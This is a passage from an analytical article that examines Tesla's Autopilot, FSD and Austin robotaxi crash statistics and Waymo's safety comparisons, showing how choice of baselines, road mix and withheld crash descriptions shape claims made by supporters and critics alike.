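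Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican administration was in office, so that gap may have more to do with who was governing than with AI. Neither question measured opinion on publishing model weights, and party would be a poor guide to that opinion because open models have defenders in both parties.

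### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has directly tested whether loyalty to a sensor, or to a policy on releasing AI models, changes how people read safety data. The claim that it does is an inference from studies of guns, taxes and immigration, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in these disputes. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions ever become signs of group membership, and most people have probably never formed a view about lidar. But the most committed people may have more at stake than an ordinary voter does. Someone who owns Tesla shares or has built a business on open models could lose money as well as status. Some incentives also encourage accuracy. A driver who overrates a Level 2 system can be hurt by the mistake, unlike a voter who misreads a table about gun bans.

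Researchers could directly test, at low cost, whether loyalty affects how people read self-driving safety data. They could relabel Kahan's table so that the rows were cars with and without lidar and the columns showed whether they had crashed within a year, then give it to Tesla owners, Waymo enthusiasts and people with no interest in either. For AI models, the rows could be attackers with and without an open-weight model, and the columns could be attacks that succeeded or failed. The study would need to separately measure prior beliefs, financial stake and attachment to a camp, because a Tesla shareholder may have all three. If the results resembled those of the largest replication, the effect of loyalty would be closer to 9 points than to 45.

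## Tesla's driver-assistance safety figures, 2017 to 2026

Arguments about Tesla's crash statistics go back to January 2017, when NHTSA closed an investigation prompted by a fatal crash in Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, when his car struck a truck's trailer. The agency found no defect and reported that Tesla's crash rate, measured in airbag deployments per million miles, had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8, after the cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers within a lane. Tesla cited the figure in March 2018 to defend Autopilot after another death.

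### The missing miles behind the 40% figure

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the data from NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued the Department of Transportation for them. It received the data in late 2018 and published a reanalysis in February 2019. The data covered 43,781 cars, but the records for more than half of those cars did not give the mileage at which Autosteer was installed.

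NHTSA had left out any miles it could not assign to the period before or after Autosteer was installed. Most of these miles belonged to cars with little recorded driving before installation, so NHTSA counted the crashes from the "before" period but not all the miles. Suppose a group of cars had 13 airbag crashes over 10 million recorded miles before installation, a rate of 1.3 per million. If the cars had actually driven 16 million miles in that period, the true rate was about 0.8, and a later rate of 0.8 would be no improvement.

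Only 5,714 cars, about 13%, had complete mileage records. Their crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had excluded most of the cars, which is true, but a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. The 59% increase is weak evidence too, because the complete records came from a small and possibly unusual group, and the firm itself doubted their quality. NHTSA had by then called its own comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. The comparison did not record whether Autosteer was on when a car crashed. The reanalysis therefore discredited the 40% figure but did not establish that Autosteer was dangerous.

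### What Tesla counts now

Tesla began publishing its own quarterly safety figures in 2018. According to InsideEVs, the first set gave one crash per 3.35 million miles with Autopilot, one per 1.92 million in Teslas without it, and a national average of one per 481,000. In November 2025 the company started a separate report for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system that also handles city streets.

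Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* puts the February 2026 figures at 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, or one per 5.3 million. Electrek reports that Tesla was still using that rate in the spring, comparing it with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. According to The Verge News, the November 2025 report gave one minor collision per 1.5 million miles with FSD. Tesla also gives figures for manually driven Teslas, separating cars with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking from early cars built without them.

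Tesla classifies a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys, and as minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It counts both kinds regardless of fault, and attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

These definitions work for crashes between cars but can miss collisions with pedestrians. If a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, the collision counts as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian dies.

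### Airbags compared with tow trucks

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger car needed towing. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says it uses this database because it matches the company's major collisions better than two others, one dominated by minor damage and one limited to deaths. But a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026) found that the database also records airbag deployments.

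Tesla had claimed that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times farther between crashes than the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups and found that the Teslas went about three times farther. He warned that even this did not make FSD three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

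Some of Tesla's national averages are estimates. The federal data lack a matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the proportions from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could skew the average in either direction, and says the comparison within its own fleet is more direct.

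### Road mix

Cars crash less often per mile on highways than on city streets, because highways have no junctions, driveways or pedestrians. A system used mostly on highways can therefore look safe without making any road safer. In this invented example, each group drives 100 million miles:

| | Assisted: miles | Assisted: crashes | Manual: miles | Manual: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 80 million | 16 | 40 million | 8 |
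| City | 20 million | 20 | 60 million | 60 |
| Total | 100 million | 36 | 100 million | 68 |

Both groups have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1 per million in cities. Yet the assisted cars have 47% fewer crashes per mile overall, entirely because a larger share of their driving was on highways.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to adjust Tesla's Autopilot crash figures for road type and driver age in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. In the raw figures, Teslas had 43% fewer crashes with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10%. When he also adjusted for driver age, the Autopilot cars had 11% more crashes. Tesla had not published its drivers' ages or a full breakdown of roads, so Goodall had to estimate both from other sources. His result shows that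 the apparent benefit could disappear after such adjustments, but the 11% is too uncertain to show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. It also does not apply to FSD.

Tesla has since released much better data on FSD. *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules, breaks down North American collisions from January to October 2025 by four road types. It compares FSD on Tesla's newest hardware with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

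| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
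| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

If FSD's collision rate on each type of road is applied to the manual group's mix of roads, the overall difference falls from 61% to 48%. Road mix therefore explains some of FSD's apparent advantage, but not most of it. Roads of the same type still differ, and drivers may use FSD on the easier ones.

### Newer cars and different drivers

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, according to figures Reuters cites. Newer cars of every make have better crash-avoidance equipment, so comparing Teslas using FSD with the national fleet overstates FSD's own effect on safety. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long criticised Tesla's statistics, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the useful comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and off. He calculated from the November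 2025 report that FSD's highway advantage was then 1.8 times on that comparison, and 5.9 times against the US average.

Comparing Teslas with one another only partly solves the problem. All the FSD cars in the European dossier have Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023, while the manual group includes cars up to about nine years older. The dossier does not adjust for car age within that group.

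Drivers also differ, and Koopman points out that FSD buyers may be more mature than other drivers and live in richer areas with better roads. He found a sign of this in Tesla's own figures. Tesla's pre-2014 cars, which lack modern safety features, went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, against 505,000 for the average US vehicle of similar age. Something other than FSD was making Tesla's numbers look better, perhaps the drivers, the places they live or the way Tesla detects crashes.

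Drivers' ages could bias the FSD figures in either direction. Crash risk per mile falls between the teens and middle age, then rises among the oldest drivers. *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* (Stinson, 2026) reports that FSD is popular with older people. If its users are mostly in their fifties and sixties, their age makes the system look safer than it is, but a large group over eighty would make it look less safe. Tesla could check this, since it knows who owns its cars, although not always who is driving.

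### Drivers who take over before impact

If a driver switches FSD off six seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual. NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control, but Koopman replies that people can take much longer when surprised. A 30-second window, however, also includes crashes that a driver caused alone after switching FSD off for an ordinary reason. Tesla could publish crash counts for both windows.

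FSD had 382 major collisions in those ten months. At the manual group's rates on the same types of road, it would have had about 750. The shorter window could explain the whole difference only if it left out roughly 370 collisions, almost as many as the 382 it included. That seems unlikely, though a smaller effect is quite possible.

Drivers' choice of when to use FSD is harder to adjust for. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. If owners switch FSD off in heavy rain, any crashes that follow count as manual-driving crashes. Koopman mentions reports that the system turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Sun glare is one of the conditions covered by a federal investigation of FSD in poor visibility.

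Drivers also prevent crashes that FSD would otherwise have had, so the collision rate measures the system and the driver together and cannot show how often the car would crash alone. Tesla includes the driver's ability to intervene among the reasons its dossier gives for the low rate.

### Missing crashes and withheld descriptions

Tesla's crash counts depend on data the cars transmit, and a crash can destroy the transmitter. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla reported receiving no data. This weakens the comparison with US averages, since federal investigators can count a crash even if the car sends no data. It matters less when comparing Teslas with one another, because a severe crash can also stop a manually driven Tesla from transmitting. Tesla does not publish a death rate for FSD, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether FSD reduces the worst crashes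 as much as it reduces airbag deployments.

Outsiders cannot check much of this through the federal crash reports. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's Level 2 total, and had withheld the written description in 99.9% of them. Tesla also routinely withholds the software version and operating conditions. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions. Tesla argued in court in 2025 that disclosure would help competitors judge its software.

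Without the descriptions, journalists have had to match the remaining details, such as the city, month and vehicle, with police and local news reports. Hill and Parkinson reported the latest matches in November 2026 in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. These matches can show that a driver-assistance system was on during a crash, but not that it caused the crash. Even with every description, researchers could not calculate a crash rate, because the mileage would still be missing.

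In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage and the data behind their safety claims. In the same letter, they asked why the agency lets Tesla withhold the details (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A mileage requirement would help Tesla if its figures are right, because its large share of crash reports may mostly reflect how much people use its systems. Lambert accepts that Tesla probably has more driver-assistance miles than any other carmaker.

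### The European figures

Tesla says the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months with the company auditing the collision data in Tesla's dossier. The dossier also says that Tesla's engineering cars drove about 793,000 miles in European tests without a collision "due to" FSD's performance. This is weak evidence, because manually driven Teslas would be expected to have fewer than two collisions, major and minor combined, over that distance at North American rates. The wording also means the count may exclude collisions that Tesla attributed to other causes, whereas Tesla's other counts include collisions regardless of fault.

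The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and four other countries had followed by late July. The first Dutch figures covered two months and 23.6 million kilometres. Vasquez, in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*, objected that the drivers were early adopters and that Tesla had compared collision counts with national death rates, which measure something else.

A later release covered 65 million kilometres in all five countries. EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that FSD covered 41.9 million highway kilometres without a collision, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions. Luck alone would produce zero collisions only about once in 5,000 tries, so it is a poor explanation for the difference. Differences in drivers, cars, weather or traffic could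 still contribute. EVANNEX claims that FSD was "8.5 times safer" on highways, but a ratio to zero has no finite value. The arithmetic gives about 8.5 only if FSD is treated as having had one collision.

### How each side picks its comparison

FSD's apparent advantage depends heavily on what FSD is compared with. The first two rows below come from Reuters' account of Tesla's older method, which included Autopilot. The last two use the 2025 figures in the European dossier.

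| Comparison | Times farther between crashes |
|---|---|
| Teslas' airbag crashes against US tow-away crashes | 10 |
| Teslas' airbag crashes against US airbag crashes | About 3 |
| FSD against manual Teslas with active safety, all roads | 2.5 |
| FSD against the same Teslas, with equal road mix | 1.9 |

Tesla's executives promoted the largest number, and its finance chief told investors that it would help sell cars. The company kept making such claims to officials even after it had better evidence. A Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). That figure is about four-fifths of annual US road deaths and assumes that Teslas using FSD replace every US vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles. The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would "look behind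 headline figures". *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers also criticised the figures Tesla gave Dutch officials.

Tesla's critics also choose figures that favour their view. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the most in any month. But FSD use had been growing fast, from about 14 million miles a day in January to 29 million by late April, so a record number of crashes was likely even if the rate per mile fell. Ignoring mileage makes this count as unsatisfactory as Tesla's charts, which ignore road type.

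Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, makes the better argument that crashes have grown faster than miles. The newsletter reports that airbag crashes off the highway rose 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and that highway ones rose 160%, to 536. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. At the 2025 rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate of major collisions by about 7%, even if neither kind of road became more dangerous. Tesla's overall rate used to look better because its miles were mostly on highways, and the shift away from them now makes it look worse. A worsening trend would be important, but showing that FSD had become less safe than a human driver, as the headline claims, would take a comparison with people driving similar cars on similar roads.

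Some distrust of Tesla is reasonable. Goodall told The Verge that he had little faith in the company's figures because of its "past deceptions", and the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes justifies his caution. That history is a reason to check the European dossier closely, but not to dismiss it.

### What the figures support

The dossier supports the limited conclusion that Teslas with FSD on and a driver supervising had about half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas with active safety features on the same broad types of road. No single known flaw in the comparison looks large enough to explain the whole difference, but several together might. Tesla says its comparisons show associations and do not estimate what FSD causes. Koopman concluded in November 2025 that nothing useful about FSD's safety could be learned from Tesla's report, which was close to right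 for the report he had at the time.

After the corrections, the figures do not support the claim that FSD is seven to ten times safer than a human driver. They also cannot settle the argument over sensors, because the manually driven Teslas in the best comparison have no lidar either. At most, they support a claim about the safety of FSD and its driver together.

Tesla has given many owners free trials of FSD, and it could use such trials to test FSD's effect more directly. It could offer them to randomly chosen cars, then compare all later crashes of those cars, whether FSD was on or off, with those of similar cars that had to wait for a trial. Turning FSD off before difficult miles would then no longer improve its record, because those miles would still count.

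## Tesla's Austin robotaxi crashes, before and after the descriptions were released

From July 2025, Tesla reported its robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, to NHTSA but withheld the written description of every one. In May 2026 it released the descriptions of all 17 crashes up to that March. Readers can now use them to check what people concluded about the crashes before the release.

The service opened in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee called a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor sat in the passenger seat. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that the service therefore counted as automated driving rather than Level 2.

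### Crash rates calculated in the dark

Even without a description, each public entry gave the month, the car's speed and movement, what it collided with and the worst injury. By mid-February 2026 there were 14 entries. The entries didn't include mileage, so Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) took the roughly 700,000 paid miles through November in Tesla's quarterly results and extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January. With 14 crashes, that is about one per 57,000 miles.

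How bad that sounds depends on how far people drive between crashes, and commentators used three different baselines:

| Human crashes counted | Miles per human crash | Divided by 57,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, including an estimate of those police never hear about | 200,000 | 3.5 times worse |
| Minor collisions, as Tesla defines them | 229,000 | 4 times worse |
| Crashes that police recorded | 500,000 | Nearly 9 times worse |

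The lowest and highest baselines, 200,000 and 500,000 miles, both appear in Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, published a few weeks earlier. It attributes the 500,000 figure to NHTSA data but does not explain how it arrived at 200,000. The 229,000 figure comes from Tesla's safety report. Electrek applies it to the average American driver, but *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) applies it to the average American driver of a Tesla. Electrek's reading fits better because Tesla pairs the figure with one major collision per 699,000 miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features go about 2 million miles between major collisions.

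*Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (EVXL) gave all three multiples and acknowledged that the baselines measure different things, but concluded that the choice of baseline mattered less than the crashes. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argued that a taxi service should be compared with taxi drivers, which raised the multiple to six. It cited a New York study in which taxi drivers' crash rates were a third lower than other drivers'.

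The mileage was also uncertain. In January, Electrek had read Tesla's chart as showing 500,000 miles through November, which with nine crashes gave one crash per 55,000 miles and the multiple of nine. In February, it put the total through November at 700,000 miles, which would have made the January rate one crash per 78,000 miles and the multiple a little over six.

The most serious problem was that the comparison counted different kinds of crashes for Tesla and for human drivers. Tesla's reports included scrapes at walking pace, which people rarely report to the police. The same method would make Waymo's cars about five times worse than human drivers on the police-recorded baseline, since Waymo had one reported crash per 98,000 miles, according to EV Powered. Yet Electrek's February article credited Waymo with 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Both figures can be right,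 because the first includes every reportable scrape and the second counts only crashes that cause injuries. But Electrek judged Tesla by the first kind of figure and Waymo by the second. Tesla had too few injuries to compare injury crash rates, which was a reason to hold off on a verdict.

### What the 17 descriptions contained

Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, lists all 17 with their speeds. They sort as follows:

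| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 | Three vehicles ran into it from behind; a motor scooter, a pedicab and a bus also made contact |
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was moving | 2 | An SUV hit it from behind at 2 mph; a car reversed into it in a parking lot |
| The Tesla hit an object | 6 | A chain, a wooden pole, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck and two kerbs, at 1 to 18 mph |
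| A remote operator was driving the Tesla | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| Other | 1 | A dog ran into the road and the Tesla hit it at 27 mph |

One of the kerb strikes could be classified differently, because uneven pavement had punctured a tyre and the flat tyre touched the kerb as the car pulled over.

Several entries had looked much worse without their descriptions. The crash with the punctured tyre had been listed as a robotaxi hitting a "fixed object" at 17 mph while driving straight. Gioino had called it perhaps the most damning of the latest crashes, and EVXL had described the speed as near-highway. In January Electrek had written that a Tesla robotaxi "hit a cyclist", but a pedicab, a pedal-powered taxi, had clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. EVXL had also described a stationary Tesla hitting a stationary bus. The bus was turning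 when its bicycle rack scraped the Tesla.

The crash that Tesla upgraded from property damage to a hospital injury five months later was minor. An SUV ran into the back of a Tesla that was creeping forward to yield, and the safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. The only other person injured was also a monitor. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that this employee had minor injuries after a remote worker drove the car over a kerb.

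### Which claims survived

Tesla's supporters had said that other people caused some of the crashes, and they were right about at least eight of the 17. Electrek had acknowledged the general point before the descriptions were released. The count of 14 crashes was also accurate, but the comparison with human drivers did not hold up after the release.

Eight of the original 14 crashes probably changed the car's speed by less than the 8 km/h Tesla requires to count a minor collision: the pole, the reversing kerb strike, the tow truck, the trailer hitch, the dog, the pedicab, the scooter and the bus. The benchmark would not count these for a human driver, and excluding them leaves at most six. At one per 229,000 miles, average drivers would have had about 3.5 in 800,000 miles, so the robotaxis' rate falls from four times the average to at most 1.7 times. If the true rates were equal, chance alone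 would produce six or more crashes about one time in seven. The national baseline also includes a lot of safer highway driving. Electrek was right that Tesla's benchmark counts collisions regardless of fault, so crashes should not be excluded just because the other driver caused them.

The descriptions also suggest that the mileage figure may be too low. In seven of the 14 crashes, the Tesla carried no passenger. If "paid miles" means miles with a paying passenger, the calculation included those crashes but left out the miles the cars drove empty. NHTSA made a similar error in its 40% figure for Autosteer. A comment on DSHR's Blog cites a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT in which about 44% of Waymo's miles were empty. If Tesla's share was similar, its cars had driven about 1.4 million miles, and all three multiples in the first table would shrink by almost half.

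Critics argued that the safety monitors, who could stop the car at any moment, may have prevented crashes that the software would otherwise have had. The released descriptions could not confirm or refute this because they cover only the crashes that happened.

The critics were also right to complain about secrecy. Most of the descriptions are a few plain sentences about who hit what, though Tesla had argued that publishing them would help its competitors. Withholding them hid both the facts that cleared Tesla's software and the two crashes that happened under remote control. EVXL had argued that readers should assume the worst about anything a company withholds. That rule has some merit as a way to press companies to publish, since it gives a company with harmless descriptions a reason to release them. But it is a poor way to estimate what happened, and in this case the worst assumption was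 far from the truth.

### How each side reported the release

TechCrunch first reported the story in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The article led with remote driving and correctly added that most of the other crashes involved someone hitting the Tesla, though the majority was narrow (eight of 15).

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* is the fullest account from a critic. It describes every crash and concedes near the top that most were not the fault of Tesla's system. It says, fairly, that Electrek had always suspected this, but it doesn't revisit the multiples of four and eight that Electrek had published three months earlier or the "fundamental performance gap" Electrek had inferred from them. It treats the remote-operator crashes and the collisions with small objects as real weaknesses.

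Alvarez is the better source on the supporters' side. The article criticizes some outlets for framing the disclosures as a major safety controversy, and it emphasizes low speeds and other drivers' mistakes. But it also includes all 17 descriptions and labels seven of them, including the collision with the dog, as contact made by Tesla's own system. Teslarati's *Tesla discloses two Robotaxi crashes to NHTSA* is more selective. It leaves out the collisions with the pole and both kerbs, though this may not come from loyalty, because TechCrunch's report, which it follows closely, leaves them out too. Its praise for Tesla's transparency is harder to defend, because the company had withheld the same descriptions for most of a year.

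The two camps still chose different headlines, but they now agreed on nearly all the facts. Tesla's critics could no longer assume that the pedicab crash had injured a cyclist, and its admirers could no longer blame another driver for the collision with the pole. This is only one case, and nobody randomly assigned readers to see the descriptions, but it suggests that some of the earlier disagreement arose because each side had filled in missing information for itself.

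The release covered only the robotaxis, not the thousands of reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla was still withholding details of a fatal Level 2 crash in October.

### Crashes under remote operators

Before the release, the public could not have known that remote operators had been driving in any of the crashes. Tesla had told lawmakers that these operators may drive a car at under 10 mph to move it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive. In both Austin crashes that involved remote driving, the car had stopped and the safety monitor had asked for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and do not drive.

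More such crashes followed. A remote operator drove a car into a tree stump in Houston, according to ArenaEV, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had formally classed one crash as a remote-operator collision. The total had reached five by October. Motorhead found that in two of the five reports Tesla had not marked a remote operator as the driver, so the operator's role appeared only in the description. It also found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. This is to be expected if those companies don't drive their cars remotely, but it does show that they can operate without remote driving.

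Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reported that every remote takeover in the data had ended in a collision. This was inevitable because the data contain only collisions. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but much less so in 50,000, and Tesla does not publish the total number of takeovers.

A better argument for concern is that the remote operators who take over when the software gets stuck have been adding crashes. They were driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, or about 12%. They make short, slow manoeuvres, so they almost certainly drive far less than 12% of the miles. Tesla's cars must therefore crash more often per mile under remote control than under the software, though this may be partly because operators take over in the most awkward places.

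Motorhead also discusses whether a service that needs remote drivers qualifies as Level 4. The engineering standard that defines the levels requires a Level 4 system to be able to stop safely without human help. A car that stops safely and then waits for a person to move it can meet that requirement. Motorhead acknowledges that the crashes do not disqualify Tesla from Level 4.

### The driverless cars

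Tesla began removing safety monitors from some cars on January 22, 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief gave investors those figures in July. NHTSA's file by then included three driverless crashes from May and three from June, so the claim holds only if none of those six crashes counts as notable. Motorhead counts three more in July, nine in August and six in September, which brings the total to 24 in nearly 2 million miles.

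The rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, or one per 83,000. With so few crashes, luck has a large effect on the count. The usual allowance for this is a Poisson interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate. The 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 17.9 crashes per million miles, or from one per 130,000 miles to one per 56,000. If the true rate were at the low end, 24 or more crashes in 2 million miles would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the high end, 24 or fewer would be equally rare.

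Tesla's mileage figures suggest that robotaxi crashes have not grown faster than miles, contrary to what Motorhead argues. Dividing the six crashes through June by the 380,000 miles announced in July gives about 16 crashes per million miles. The other 18 crashes came over roughly 1.6 million more miles, or about 11 per million. The monthly count rose mainly because the cars were driving much more. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show improvement.

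The rate also did not rise when the monitors left. The first 14 crashes work out to 17.5 per million miles, and the interval of 9.6 to 29.4 overlaps the interval for driverless cars. This is mild evidence that monitors had not been preventing a great many crashes. But Tesla also updated its software and expanded to other cities, and the two mileage totals may not count the same kind of driving.

Against the police-recorded baseline of one crash per 500,000 miles, the driverless cars would appear to crash six times as often as human drivers. That comparison repeats the mistake of February 2026, and it won't be valid until someone sorts the 24 crashes by severity, as researchers have done for Waymo. The official injury labels are not enough for this. One driverless crash in September is labeled "minor with hospitalization". According to the description in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous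 vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders claimed to have sought medical care.

Serious crashes would be more informative, but the cars have not driven far enough. According to Tesla's figures, average American drivers have a crash that needs a tow truck about once every 700,000 miles, or roughly three times in 2 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have about a 1 in 20 chance of having no such crash over that distance.

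Newer filings also include the Cybercab, a two-seater that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals. It entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, eight Cybercab crashes had been reported, but only four involved driverless cars, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The other four, including the fastest, a 53 mph collision in Florida, involved test versions with steering wheels and human supervisors. Counting all eight against the driverless service would double its Cybercab crash count.

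### Tesla's service and its cameras

Tesla's Austin robotaxi service is small, and its known crashes through September were mostly slow and minor. The service has had recurring trouble with judging clearance at close range and with handing control to a remote driver. The available mileage is too small to show whether the cars have more or fewer severe crashes than human drivers. It therefore doesn't support critics' claims that the cars crash at some multiple of the human rate, or any claim that the service has proved itself.

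Some writers have nevertheless used the crashes as evidence about sensors. Loynds goes from the list of Cybercab crashes to the car's lack of lidar. But in one of those crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind, and no sensor on the Cybercab would have made the other driver brake.

The six collisions with objects are more relevant, and Electrek suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped. This is quite plausible for the pole, since ultrasonic parking sensors warn of obstacles behind a reversing car. But a car can clip a tow truck because it did not detect the truck, misjudged its own width or planned a path through too narrow a gap. Only the first is clearly a sensing failure, and the descriptions do not show which occurred. Lidar has not prevented such errors in Waymo's cars. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* notes that Waymo issued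 a recall over a problem similar to the one that caused Tesla's software to hit chains and gates in parking lots.

Night driving would be a better test of the cameras, but the early record lacks most of it because the service used to close at 11 p.m. Loynds reports that Tesla now offers rides around the clock. If Tesla published its mileage by hour, anyone could compare its crash rates in daylight and after dark, and check whether Waymo's rate rises as much at night on the same streets.

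## Waymo's crash record and the independent recounts

Waymo's researchers report that its driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies autonomous systems, calculated that the cars crash more than four times as often as humans do. Both used the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and their study periods overlap.

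*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Waymo employees, covered 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers had, and 85% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Cummings studied crashes in California from December 2021 to November 2023. She found about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo and 224 for average drivers on non-interstate roads, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025).

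### One crash rate against four baselines

Most of the gap comes from what each side counted. A count from the federal reports for those years includes scrapes that few people would report to the police. In about half of the crashes in Waymo's study, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Cummings's human baseline appears to include only police-reported crashes and to count each crash once, no matter how many cars it involves. Waymo's rate counts every Waymo that crashes, so the human rate should count every car too. Kusano and colleagues use a national police-reported rate of 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles on surface streets. Dividing that by about 1.8 to count crashes instead of vehicles gives 2.28, almost the same as Cummings's 2.24.

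The table compares her rate for Waymo, 10 per million miles, with her baseline and with three national ones from Waymo's study.

| Human baseline | Per million miles | Waymo's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings's figure for average drivers | 2.24 | 4.5 times as high |
| Police-reported crashes, counting every vehicle | 4.10 | 2.4 times as high |
| The same, plus an estimate of unreported crashes | 9.40 | About equal |
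| Private cars fitted with recording equipment | 20.2 | Half as high |

Waymo's researchers called their comparison of all crashes inconclusive because nobody knows how many minor crashes human drivers have. Their results for police-reported and injury crashes are more reliable because the Waymo and human figures count similar events. These results still depend on the researchers' choices. For example, the 85% reduction in injury crashes uses a human baseline raised to account for unreported injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction is 79%.

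Cummings did not consider her crash rates scientifically valid, and most of her study concerned the causes of crashes. She told Land Line that Waymo was at best on a par with ride-hailing drivers, whose crash rate she put at nearly 1,400 per 100 million miles, and she asked what was going on with those drivers. The sixfold gap between them and average drivers probably reflects differences in reporting more than in driving.

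### The campaign against Cummings

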